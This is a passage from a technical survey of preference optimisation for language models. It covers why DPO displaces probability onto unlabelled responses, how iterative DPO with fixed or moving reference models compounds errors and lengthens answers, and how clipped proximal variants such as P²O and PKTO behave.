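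Their explanation is that the update follows the difference between the model's representations of the two responses. If the responses are similar, most of what they have in common cancels, and the remainder may point more strongly towards a third response than towards the preferred one. "No" and "Never" share their negative meaning, just as water and butter are both things to put on a burn. To find the risky pairs, Razin and colleagues add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, giving $H^+$ and $H^-$, and compute

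$$\langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2.$$

A higher score means a more similar pair and more displacement. In the paper's test on unsafe requests, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse more often cut its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this, and worked better than adding a supervised loss on the preferred responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also attributes displacement to similarity within pairs, and reports that after DPO the probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses drop sharply on test data.

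A response's probability should sometimes fall during training. The best policy makes a response more likely only if its reward exceeds $\beta \log Z(x)$, so a mediocre response that happened to win its comparison should become rarer. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) calculates how high this threshold is when the reward is a response's rank among the reference model's own answers. At $\beta = 0.1$ the best policy raises the probability of only the top 23% of those answers, and at $\beta = 0.01$ only the top 5%. The paper's method, QRPO, fits a target for each scored response instead of a difference within a pair. With a small $\beta$ it also lowered the probability of most training responses, and models improved quickly before getting sharply worse. The result depends on which responses gain the lost probability, and a loss computed only on old responses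 doesn't directly control that.

### Explanations based on gradients

Two analyses trace the problem to an imbalance between the two halves of the loss. Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *3D-Properties*, differentiate the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability and find

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^-} \Big/ \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}{\partial \pi^+} = -\frac{\pi^+}{\pi^-},$$

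where $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ are the policy's probabilities for the preferred and rejected responses. If these are 0.60 and 0.06, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the rejected one. As $\pi^-$ approaches zero, with $\beta$ below 1, the derivative for the rejected response grows without limit and the one for the preferred response vanishes. The title's three Ds are the results they expect: a drastic drop in the rejected response, degradation into merely suppressing it, and dispersion of probability to unseen responses.

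They reproduced the pattern in a small network with four prompts and ten possible responses, two of which never appeared in the training pairs. Preferred responses first became more likely, then declined, and the two unseen responses gained probability. To slow the fall of rejected responses in real models, they gave those responses a separate, smaller $\beta$. This helped, but on a poetry task performance stopped improving consistently once this $\beta$ dropped below about 0.08.

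Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same ratio and ask which responses DPO pushes hardest. They define the net push $w(y)$ on a response $y$ as the number of comparisons it should win minus the number that the policy's current probabilities predict. Their theorem assumes that all responses lie on a line, that the policy's probability and the reward peak at different points, and that the dataset samples pairs evenly along the whole line. Under conditions on how fast both curves fall away, every peak or trough of $w(y)$ lies outside the stretch between those two points, so the responses between the policy's favourites and the labellers' favourites don't get DPO's strongest push.

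A loss with balanced derivatives would multiply the update to each response by that response's current probability, concentrating updates on responses the policy gives. In a simulation with 100 responses, losses with and without balanced derivatives behaved very differently on evenly sampled pairs but similarly on pairs drawn from the model's own distribution. This supports the view that the mismatch between data and policy causes the harm and the form of the loss only makes it worse.

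The derivatives are weaker evidence than they look. Training changes a model's probabilities only through its weights, and changing the weights barely moves the probability of a rare response, which cancels the huge derivative. Measured in log-probabilities, DPO pushes the two responses equally hard in opposite directions, just as a reward model's loss pushes its two scores. Ma, Shi and colleagues also assume that training on one response leaves the underlying scores of the others almost untouched. Under that assumption, a small update on a single pair always makes the preferred response more likely, so the burn example could not occur. Similarity between responses, which the assumption rules out, is the better-supported cause of displacement, but the theorem shows that badly placed data can misdirect DPO even without such similarity.

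### Correcting old pairs with importance sampling

If the trouble comes from training on responses that the policy no longer gives, one remedy is to reweight them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, begin with the KL penalty, which DPO is supposed to include implicitly. Let $\rho$ be the margin divided by $\beta$. For small $\rho$, the DPO loss is approximately

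$$\log 2 - \frac{\beta}{2}\rho + \frac{\beta^2}{8}\rho^2.$$

The middle term rewards a wider margin, and the last term restrains it. When the pairs come from the current policy, the last term's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the KL divergence, so the term acts as a real KL penalty. When the pairs come from the reference model, this holds only while the policy is close to that model. Further away, where restraint matters most, the term can instead push probability off both labelled responses and onto others.

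The importance sampling that PPO applies to single tokens can also work on whole responses. With samples from a distribution $Q$, the weight $P/Q$ recovers an average under $P$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}[f(y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim Q}\!\left[\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\, f(y)\right].$$

A response that has become twice as common under the policy counts double, and one that has become half as common counts half. For DPO, Nguyen and colleagues multiply each pair's loss by the product of the weights of its two responses:

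$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} \times \frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}.$$

In the last row of the burn table, water has a weight of 0.225 and butter 0.011, so their pair has a weight of 0.0025 and training on it has almost stopped.

The weights become unreliable as the policy moves because a few samples dominate the average. In that same row, ice has a weight of 4.5, so a pair in which both answers are ice would have a weight of about 20. A common rule of thumb divides the number of samples by the average squared weight, which would make 1,000 pairs sampled from the reference model equivalent to about 59 from the current policy. The problem is much worse for real responses, because a response's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. For a 300-token answer, the weight is over two million if every token has become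 5% more likely, and about one five-millionth if every token has become 5% less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues therefore cap the weights. They tested the method on summarisation with Llama-3.2-3B, using a separate reward model as the true standard of quality. With a weak penalty, $\beta = 0.01$, most of the other methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The reweighted method improved or held steady and stopped at a KL divergence of about 30 nats. Its gains in conversation were smaller. On Anthropic's dialogues, GPT-4 favoured the method's answers over the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, against 71.1% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the method scored 6.3% and DPO 5.8%, while χPO, which penalises large probability ratios more heavily, scored 6.9%.

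The method appears to work mainly by gradually limiting how much the model learns from the pairs. The average weight fell throughout training, so fewer and fewer pairs had any influence, and Nguyen and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping. This is valuable because the method needs no test set to decide when to stop. But if none of the pairs involves ice, reweighting them can't add a judgement about it.

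### Which pairs to collect

A developer who will label only once can still choose where the responses come from. Yan and colleagues compared four fixed datasets of mathematics solutions for two sizes of the Baichuan2 model. The model's own solutions were the best and worst of eight attempts, as chosen by GPT-4. The outside ones were the textbook solution as the preferred response and an answer by a weaker model, Qwen1.5-7B, as the rejected one. The last two columns give the share of test answers to which GPT-4 awarded full marks:

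| Preferred response | Rejected response | 13B model | 33B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | No DPO training | 32.2% | 44.5% |
| Model's own | Model's own | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Textbook | Model's own | 32.9% | 44.2% |
| Model's own | Qwen1.5-7B | 28.3% | 44.5% |
| Textbook | Qwen1.5-7B | 26.8% | 46.6% |

Pairs written entirely by the model worked best at both sizes, and the probability of the rejected responses also fell most slowly with them. Using rejected responses from other sources clearly hurt the smaller model's performance. The effect on the larger model was less clear, since pairs written entirely by other sources came second. Pairing a textbook solution with the model's own mistake is common but gave little or no benefit.

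Pairing a model's best answer with its worst makes the label least likely to be wrong, but it does not reliably produce the most useful training pair. Matrenok and colleagues sampled six responses per prompt from the initial model and scored them with a reward model. They then built one dataset that paired the best response with the worst and another that paired two at random. After DPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on prompts from the Magpie-Air dataset, test reward rose from 0.1519 to 0.1804 with random pairs and to 0.1761 with best-versus-worst pairs. Across two models and two datasets, with and without extra supervised training beforehand, random pairs won only two of eight comparisons on test reward, both with Llama on Magpie-Air. Each result comes from a single training run per setting, so the small differences could be noise. Random pairs may sometimes do better because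 the best and worst answers are unusual, and training only on them teaches the model little about the ordinary answers in between.

Distribution shift can also arise within each round of iterative DPO. If a new round started from the last row of the burn table, about nine in ten sampled answers would recommend ice, and labellers could then mark it down. But once training on those pairs began, similar responses could again push probability towards something unlabelled. The implicit KL penalty would weaken with distance, and the loss would not reflect the change before the next round of sampling.

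## The case for renewing the data in rounds

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss but trains each round on new pairs from the current policy. Its advocates want the policy to learn from its current mistakes, as in on-policy RLHF, without sampling inside the training loop.

### The algorithm

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Workflow*, published a recipe that groups with modest budgets could reproduce. They began with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model after supervised fine-tuning. Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model trained on public preference data took the labellers' place. A round had five steps:

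1. Take 20,000 prompts that earlier rounds have not used.
2. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the current policy, half of them at a lower temperature, which favours likely tokens.
3. Score every response with the reward model.
4. Pair the best response to each prompt with the worst, and drop the prompt if the two are identical.
5. Train the policy on the pairs with the DPO loss, using $\beta = 0.1$ and the original fine-tuned model as the reference.

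The trained policy then writes the responses for the next round. After three rounds, developers keep whichever policy does best on a validation set.

In the formal version of the algorithm, every round restarts from the original model and trains on all the pairs collected so far. Three rounds therefore use 20,000, 40,000 and 60,000 pairs, or 120,000 in total. Dong and colleagues instead carried the weights over from one round to the next, which halved the training time without hurting performance.

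Sampling several responses per prompt helps most when the policy has drifted. Two samples from the policy that came to recommend ice for burns would include both ice and another answer only 17% of the time, and the policy can't learn that ice is worse without such a pair. Eight samples would include at least one answer other than ice 55% of the time, and pairing the best with the worst would then compare such an answer with ice. The chosen responses also stay close to what the policy normally writes, because picking the best of eight shifts the distribution by at most 1.2 nats.

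### Why its advocates prefer rounds

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) starts its theoretical case from the gaps in coverage that any finite dataset leaves. These gaps matter more because the policy may have to move far from the original model. In Anthropic's 2022 experiments with PPO, the KL divergence from the original model passed 25 nats. At that distance, a typical response from the policy is about 72 billion times as likely as it was under the original model, so no realistic number of samples from the original would contain one like it.

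Moving in stages makes such responses reachable. Xiong and colleagues illustrate this with rejection sampling, which draws responses from one distribution and discards some so that the rest follow another. Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that the best response to a prompt has a reward about 1 higher than a typical one. Going directly from the original model to the best policy would keep only about one sample in 22,000. With eleven stages, each tilted further towards high rewards than the last, every stage keeps about 40% of its samples. Iterative DPO does not filter its samples, but it benefits from stages for the same reason, since a response that is very rare under the original model can be common under a policy halfway to the target. Kim and colleagues have since proved, under simplifying assumptions, that this improvement in coverage speeds up convergence.

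New responses are most useful if they also differ from one another. In the theoretical algorithm, one policy gives the best answer the existing data support, while a second explores answers whose rewards are still uncertain, without moving too far from the first policy. Nobody has an exact formula for this uncertainty in a neural network, so pairing the best and worst of eight samples serves as a practical substitute.

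Collecting data in rounds also suits human labellers. Xiong and colleagues cite Anthropic and Meta, which had crowdworkers evaluate updated models about once a week. Meta began its Llama 2 project with 1.5 million public comparisons and added about 1.4 million of its own. Both companies trained on the results with reinforcement learning, so the argument for renewing the data is older than iterative DPO.

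Early results were encouraging. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model picks a model's answers over GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias towards long answers. Dong and colleagues' model scored 10.2% on the length-controlled version after supervised fine-tuning, 22.5% after ordinary DPO and 31.3% after iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, the scores were 5.6%, 22.4% and 29.1%. The two DPO runs used different training data, so the gap between them does not measure the effect of rounds alone.

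### Fixed and moving reference models

New samples make the data match the policy at the start of each round, but they do not limit how far the policy moves over training as a whole. That distance depends heavily on which model serves as the reference.

If the original model remains the reference, every round has the same objective and therefore the same best policy, $\pi^*$. If one round reached $\pi^*$ exactly, later rounds could not improve on it. The only benefit of new data is therefore a better estimate of $\pi^*$.

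Many versions of iterative DPO instead take the policy from the previous round as the new reference. An exact round then applies the full reward tilt to a policy that already has it:

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{k-1}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi_K(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

$\pi_0$ is the original model. After $K$ rounds the tilt is $K$ times as strong, which is the same as one round with $\beta$ divided by $K$. Kim and colleagues pointed this out in January 2026 for REBEL, a method that fits the policy's log-probability ratios to differences in reward, and for DPO with the same moving reference. As the number of rounds grows, the policy collapses onto the single response with the highest reward.

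The earlier example with two equally likely responses shows how quickly this happens. Response A has a reward of 1, B has a reward of 0, and $\beta = 1$. With a fixed reference, the probability of A is 0.731 after any number of exact rounds, and the policy stays 0.11 nats from the original model. With a moving reference, the numbers are:

| Rounds completed | Probability of A | Nats from the previous policy | Nats from the original model | Value of the original objective |
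|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | – | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.067 | 0.328 | 0.553 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.031 | 0.502 | 0.450 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | under 0.001 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

The policy keeps moving further from the original model, but the KL penalty in each round covers only its distance from the previous policy. That distance shrinks every round, so training appears to be converging. By the third round, the policy does worse on the original objective than a model with no preference training.

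Whether this is a fault depends on what the penalty is for. Xiong and colleagues treat closeness to the original model as part of the goal, so they always keep that model as the reference. They contrast their method with an iterative DPO project at Snorkel AI that changed the reference each round, and compare such designs to algorithms that maximise the reward alone. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, analyse methods in which a model trains against its own earlier versions. In their theory, an update penalised for leaving the last policy is a step of mirror descent, an optimisation technique that restrains how far each step moves. On this view, a round of iterative DPO is one large proximal step, and the penalty steadies training without defining its goal. INPO, which they also discuss, adds a separate penalty for leaving the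 original model.

A moving reference multiplies the labeller's errors along with the reward. It would be harmless if the reward captured exactly what people want and variety did not matter. Suppose a reward model gives long answers an undeserved bonus of 0.1, and $\beta = 0.1$. With a fixed reference, the bonus makes a long answer 2.7 times as likely relative to a short one, however many rounds follow. With a moving reference, the factor grows to 20 after three rounds. Real training stops well short of each round's optimum, so the drift is slower than in this example, but in the same direction.

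Kim and colleagues propose two remedies. The simpler is to keep the original reference. The other keeps the moving reference but subtracts from each reward the part the policy has already learned, $\beta\log(\pi_k/\pi_0)$. In the two-response example, A's reward lead is 1 and the policy learns an implicit lead of 1 in the first round, so the subtraction leaves no lead to push the policy further. Developers can also subtract only a fraction of the learned part. In their test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, REBEL's length-controlled score on AlpacaEval peaked at 43.8% in the third round and fell to 42.9% by the fifth, while a version with partial subtraction was still improving at 44.1%. DPO with a fixed reference rose from 39.8% to 43.2% and then 45.4% over its three rounds. The results match the prediction, although REBEL's decline was less than one point.

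### How label errors pass into the next round

A moving reference also makes past mistakes harder to correct. Suppose a second round begins with the policy that recommends ice for burns. The original model recommended water twice as often as ice, but the first round multiplied the odds of ice by $e^3$, or about 20. A labeller now prefers water to ice, with a reward difference of 2 and $\beta = 1$.

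If the reference is the original model, this pair has a margin of −3 and a weight of 0.95 in the DPO loss, and an exact fit would make water about 15 times as likely as ice. If the reference is the ice-recommending policy, the margin starts at zero and the weight at 0.5, and an exact fit would still leave ice more likely than water. The first round's error has become part of the baseline for the next round, and the same happens to an error caused by a wrong label.

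Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, measured the effect of wrong labels on iterative DPO with a moving reference. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness data, labelled the responses with a reward model, and swapped a random share of the labels in each round. The table gives the percentage of answers that a GPT-4.1-nano judge preferred to those of the original fine-tuned model. The last column is for their remedy, TPMM-DPO:

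| Labels swapped | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3 with TPMM-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 | 68.4 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 | 58.9 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 | 50.1 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 | 46.4 |

With 70% of the labels swapped, most of them are wrong, and each round moves the policy further in the wrong direction. The results for 10% and 30% are more surprising. Most labels are still correct, so the formula for exact rounds predicts continued improvement, yet the third round made the model worse. Fu and Xue attribute the decline to errors that accumulate through the reference model. The decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, UltraFeedback, where the win rate with 10% of labels swapped fell from 57.4% to 51.1% in the third round.

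TPMM-DPO uses a weighted average of the parameters of all the policies so far as the reference, instead of the latest policy. It chooses the weights by how well the averaged model predicts the preference labels, and adds a term that prevents all the weight from going to one policy. Without that term, nearly all the weight went to a single policy, and the win rate at 10% noise was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. Equal weights gave 63.7%.

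The method helps by about seven points even when every label is intact, so resistance to noise can't fully explain the gain. Including earlier policies in the average also keeps the reference closer to the starting point, which may account for part of it. No run in the experiment kept the original model as the reference throughout, so it is unclear how much of the third-round decline came from changing the reference. rDPO, which corrects the loss for the rate of wrong labels, reached 65.9% at 10% noise, so better treatment of the labels may provide much of the benefit of a better reference. Neither kind of averaging makes training work when half or more of the labels are wrong.

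### Why answers grow longer

Length is the most visible sign of shift across rounds. *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) first compared two single-round DPO runs on Mistral-7B, with the same model ranking the responses in both. Mistral's answers on AlpacaEval averaged 1,623 characters after training on other models' responses and 2,198 after training on its own. The ordinary win rate rose from 16.4% to 25.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose only from 20.8% to 23.7%, so much of the apparent improvement came from length, a problem that further rounds made worse.

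They suspect that the cause is the similarity of a model's own responses. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, preferred and rejected responses scored 0.86 when Mistral wrote both, compared with 0.64 for the outside pairs. The average log-probabilities of the Mistral pairs were also close, at −107.8 and −110.4, while those of the outside pairs were about 100 nats apart. A labeller has little basis for choosing between two such similar answers, but DPO still trains the model to favour one over the other.

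Dong and colleagues attribute more of the growth in length to the labeller. The correlation between length and score averaged only 0.06 in their reward model, yet iterative training made answers much longer than those of the fine-tuned model. When they switched to UltraRM-13B, a reward model with a correlation of 0.19, answers were about 14% longer still and the length-controlled score fell from 31.3% to 20.7%. These runs used a fixed reference, so length can grow without the compounding that a moving reference causes. The two explanations are compatible. If eight answers are almost equally good, even a slight preference for length can decide which one wins, and the policy is then trained on thousands of pairs with the same bias.

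The direct remedy is to penalise length in the reward. Dong and colleagues subtracted 0.001 from the reward for every character, which shortened the final model's answers by 42%. The length-controlled score on AlpacaEval rose from 31.3% to 38.1%, but the score on Arena-Hard, which then had no correction for length, fell from 29.1% to 22.1%. That drop may come partly from the judge's bias toward long answers and partly from a real loss of useful detail, but the scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

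Shen and colleagues changed the loss instead. Let $s_\theta$ be the log of the ratio between the preferred and rejected responses' probabilities under the policy, and $s_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same quantity under the reference model. Their loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s_\theta - (1+\alpha)\, s_{\mathrm{ref}})\big), \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

plus a supervised term that keeps the preferred response likely. With $\alpha = 0$, the first term is the ordinary DPO loss. A positive $\alpha$ gives more weight to pairs on which the reference model agrees with the label, and less to those on which it disagrees. With $\alpha\beta = 0.1$, a preferred response that the reference model finds 20 nats less likely than the rejected one starts with a weight of only 0.12, instead of the usual 0.5. Long responses usually have low probabilities, so the change acts partly as a length penalty, as Shen and colleagues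 acknowledge.

With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this method reached a length-controlled score of 46.2% with answers averaging 1,977 characters. SPPO, another iterative method that used the same prompt source and ranking model, scored 38.8% with 2,066 characters. The new loss slows the growth in length but does not stop it. On Mistral-7B, answers still grew to 2,423 characters, longer than after one round of ordinary DPO on the model's own responses.

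### How much later rounds add

Even when scores keep rising, they rise more slowly. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, divided about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback into three parts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for one round on each. They also tested POWER-DL, their own alternative to DPO. The last row gives the results of a single run of each method on all the prompts, with responses from the initial model:

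| | DPO, Arena-Hard | DPO, AlpacaEval | POWER-DL, Arena-Hard | POWER-DL, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 23.0 | 33.4 | 23.0 | 33.4 |
| Round 1 | 31.6 | 40.0 | 34.4 | 41.4 |
| Round 2 | 37.8 | 42.2 | 39.8 | 43.5 |
| Round 3 | 38.8 | 42.4 | 42.1 | 46.6 |
| Single run on all prompts | 38.4 | 44.2 | 41.5 | 49.0 |

On Arena-Hard, DPO gained 8.6 points in the first round, 6.2 in the second and 1.0 in the third. On the length-controlled version of AlpacaEval, the third round added only 0.2. On Arena-Hard, a single run on all the prompts did about as well as three rounds, and on AlpacaEval it did better. Most of the improvement in this experiment seems to have come from training on more of the model's own responses, and little from renewing them.

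Shen and colleagues instead found that, for a fixed total number of pairs, more rounds with fewer pairs each gave better peak performance and steadier training, though the returns diminished as the rounds became very short. But they updated the reference model every round, so more rounds also weakened the effective KL penalty. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the benefit came from fresher responses or from the looser limit on how far the policy could move.

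POWER-DL addresses the risk that a response wins or loses by luck when the data contain few comparisons like it. It divides each response's log-probability by its length and adds a supervised term for preferred responses. It also moves each label gradually towards the value at which that label would stop changing the model. The model still learns from frequent comparisons, but rare ones lose their influence before they change it much. POWER-DL kept improving for longer than DPO, gaining 3.1 points on AlpacaEval in the third round compared with DPO's 0.2. But after three rounds it still scored 2.4 points lower than a single run of the same method on all the prompts.

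## The case for limiting how far each update moves the model

Each round of iterative DPO needs new responses and new labels. Proximal methods are meant to get more out of existing data by keeping each update small enough for the data to stay useful.

A gradient gives the best direction for a small change to the current weights, and it becomes less reliable as the weights move. Methods that limit movement for this reason are called trust-region methods, after the region around the current policy where the estimate is trusted. In PPO, the snapshot also generated the samples, so a policy that stays near its snapshot stays near its data too. When a method applies the same limit to stored preference pairs, staying near the snapshot no longer ensures this, because the snapshot may have generated none of the data.

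### P²O: a clipped ratio inside the preference loss

Liu and colleagues designed P²O for developers who want to take several training steps on each stored pair. They argue that DPO becomes unstable under such reuse because nothing in its loss limits how far the policy moves from one step to the next. P²O therefore combines two measurements of each response:

$$h(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}, \qquad \rho(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y\mid x)}.$$

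The first is DPO's implicit reward, which measures movement since training began. The second is PPO's ratio, computed for the whole response, which measures movement since the last snapshot. DPO's margin is $h^+ - h^-$. P²O multiplies each implicit reward by its ratio, once as it stands and once with the ratio clipped:

$$\tilde\Delta = \rho^+ h^+ - \rho^- h^-,$$

$$\tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{clip}} = \mathrm{clip}(\rho^+, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,h^+ - \mathrm{clip}(\rho^-, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,h^-.$$

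The loss uses the smaller of the two margins and adds a penalty for distance from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{P^2O}} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(\tilde\Delta, \tilde\Delta_{\mathrm{clip}})\big) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Training runs in two nested loops:

1. The outer loop draws a mini-batch of stored pairs and copies the current policy as the snapshot.
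2. The inner loop takes $K$ gradient steps on that mini-batch, recomputing $h$ and $\rho$ each time.
3. If the ratios drift too far from 1 on average, the inner loop can stop early.
4. The outer loop then draws the next mini-batch and takes a new snapshot.

Liu and colleagues used $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and $K = 3$. This range is narrow because the ratio covers a whole response. A 300-token answer reaches the upper limit when its tokens become 0.05% more likely on average.

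The clip is meant to keep the policy near its snapshot, and the penalty is meant to keep it near the reference model. Neither moves the policy closer to the distribution that produced the stored responses.

### Why the clip does not stop an update

In P²O, a response whose ratio leaves the range can still contribute a gradient, although Liu and colleagues say it contributes none, as in PPO. PPO multiplies the ratio by an advantage, a fixed number, so a clipped term is constant, whereas P²O multiplies it by $h$, which still depends on the policy. Fixing the ratio at 1.15 leaves $1.15\,h^+$, and the loss can still fall if the preferred response becomes more likely. The gradient formula in their appendix gives a clipped response a weight of 1.15 or 0.85, not zero.

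The burn example shows a further difference from PPO. Suppose the reference model recommends water 40% of the time and butter 40%, the snapshot recommends them 50% and 30% of the time, and the current policy 60% and 24%. With $\beta = 1$:

| | Ratio to snapshot | Clipped ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (preferred) | 1.20 | 1.15 | 0.405 |
| Butter (rejected) | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.511 |

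Both ratios have left the range in the intended direction, where PPO would stop. The unclipped margin is 0.895 and the clipped margin is 0.900, so the minimum is the unclipped margin and the clip has no effect. Butter's implicit reward is negative, so a lower ratio shrinks its contribution to the margin instead of increasing it.

The ratio also changes the gradient before any clipping. At the start of an inner loop, DPO would push up the log-probability of the preferred response with strength $\beta$, while P²O pushes with strength $\beta + h^+$. Liu and colleagues treat $h^+$ as negligible while the policy is close to the reference model. But once a response falls below about 37% of its reference probability, $h$ is less than $-\beta$ and the push reverses. In the last row of the earlier burn table, where water had fallen from 40% to 9%, P²O would begin by making water even less likely and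 butter more likely. Developers could avoid this by treating the ratio as a constant weight when they compute the gradient, as in the appendix formula.

### The stated guarantees

The first guarantee is that if the ratios for all possible responses stay within $\varepsilon$ of 1, the KL divergence from the snapshot is at most about $\varepsilon^2/(1-\varepsilon)$, or 0.026 nats at $\varepsilon = 0.15$. But Liu and colleagues assume this limit on the ratios only for responses in the dataset. Two stored answers usually account for a tiny share of the policy's probability, so the rest of its distribution could change almost completely without affecting their ratios.

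A second result is meant to rule out serious setbacks. Let $V$ be the average of $\log\sigma$ of the P²O margin and $V_0$ the same average for the DPO margin, so that higher is better for both. The theorem states that any policy within the clipping range satisfies

$$V(\theta) \;\ge\; V_0(\theta_{\mathrm{old}}) - \frac{\varepsilon^2}{8\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(h^+ - h^-)^2\big].$$

The condition limits the size of a move but not its direction. From the snapshot in the example, a policy could move back to 43% water and 34% butter with every ratio still in range. $V$ would be −0.58, below the −0.47 that the theorem guarantees, so the theorem also needs an assumption about the update's direction.

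The convergence theorem covers $T$ snapshots with $K$ steps each:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}(\theta_i)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2(\mathcal{L}_0 - \mathcal{L}^*)}{\eta T K} + K\varepsilon^2 G^2.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_0$ and $\mathcal{L}^*$ are the starting and lowest possible losses, $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is an upper bound on the gradient. A small left-hand side means that training has nearly converged. More steps per snapshot shrink the first term but enlarge the second, so the best $K$ is proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that tighter clipping allows more reuse and that P²O needs fewer distinct pairs than DPO.

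The supporting argument for reusing pairs is that $K$ steps on the same $B$ pairs reduce noise about as much as one step on $KB$ pairs. That requires the errors in successive steps to be nearly independent, which is implausible because a mislabelled pair stays mislabelled at every step. Repeated steps can fit the stored judgements more closely, but they add no information about what people prefer.

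### How small limits compound

As with PPO, small steps within the limit can add up to a very large change over a whole run. If a response's probability rises by the full 15% at every snapshot, the response is $1.15^{10} \approx 4$ times as likely after ten snapshots. Liu and colleagues trained on 400 pairs in mini-batches of eight for two passes, giving 100 snapshots. A 15% rise at each would make a response about 1.2 million times as likely.

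The clip also covers only the pairs in the current mini-batch. Each pair appears in two of the 100 mini-batches, and during the other 98, training on other pairs can change the probabilities of its responses by any amount. Only the penalty for moving away from the reference model limits the total change.

KL limits also compound. In the earlier example of iterative DPO with a moving reference, the KL divergences of the first three rounds added up to 0.209 nats, but the policy ended 0.502 nats from the original model, because small steps in the same direction produce a total KL divergence larger than the sum of their individual divergences.

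### PKTO and a moving baseline

PKTO, the companion method to P²O, addresses implicit rewards that keep growing over training. It borrows from KTO, an alternative to DPO named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which judges each response against a baseline instead of against its partner. The baseline $z$ is the average log-ratio between policy and reference model on the preferred responses in the mini-batch. PKTO replaces the two implicit rewards with

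$$u^+ = h^+ - z, \qquad u^- = z - h^-,$$

and keeps the same ratios, clipping and loops. If drift raises the implicit rewards of all preferred responses by the same amount, $z$ rises with them and $u^+$ stays roughly where it was. Separate weights for the two halves of the margin let developers rely more on whichever kind of label they trust.

The printed margin subtracts the second half, giving $\rho^+u^+ - \rho^-u^-$ when the weights are equal. Since $u^-$ already contains a minus sign, this would reward the policy for making rejected responses more likely. It also does not reduce to P²O when $z = 0$, although Liu and colleagues say it should. A plus sign fixes both problems, so the minus is probably a misprint. In the corrected formula with equal weights, the baseline $z$ cancels whenever both ratios are 1, so it acts only through the ratio weighting.

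PKTO also estimates the KL penalty from stored text, as the average log-ratio on preferred responses, instead of from the policy's own responses. This matters when preferred responses lose probability. In the last row of the burn table, the estimate would be −1.49 even though the policy had moved 1.21 nats from the reference model, so the penalty would miss the kind of drift that most needs restraint.

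*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, despite its name, addresses this loss of probability more than the size of each step. It calls the underlying problem likelihood underdetermination, because comparisons leave absolute probabilities open, and breaks the DPO loss into parts to find the cause. A method closer to P²O comes from supervised fine-tuning, which also reuses fixed data. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) added a trust-region limit and found that training stayed stable for longer, with better results on unfamiliar tasks and no loss on familiar ones.

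### P3O: pairs of fresh samples

An older method with a confusingly similar name keeps the link between the snapshot and the data. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, proposed P3O as a replacement for PPO within RLHF. The snapshot writes two responses to each prompt, a reward model scores both, and the update depends only on the difference between the scores. Before any correction for movement since the snapshot, the gradient is the average of

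$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}.$$

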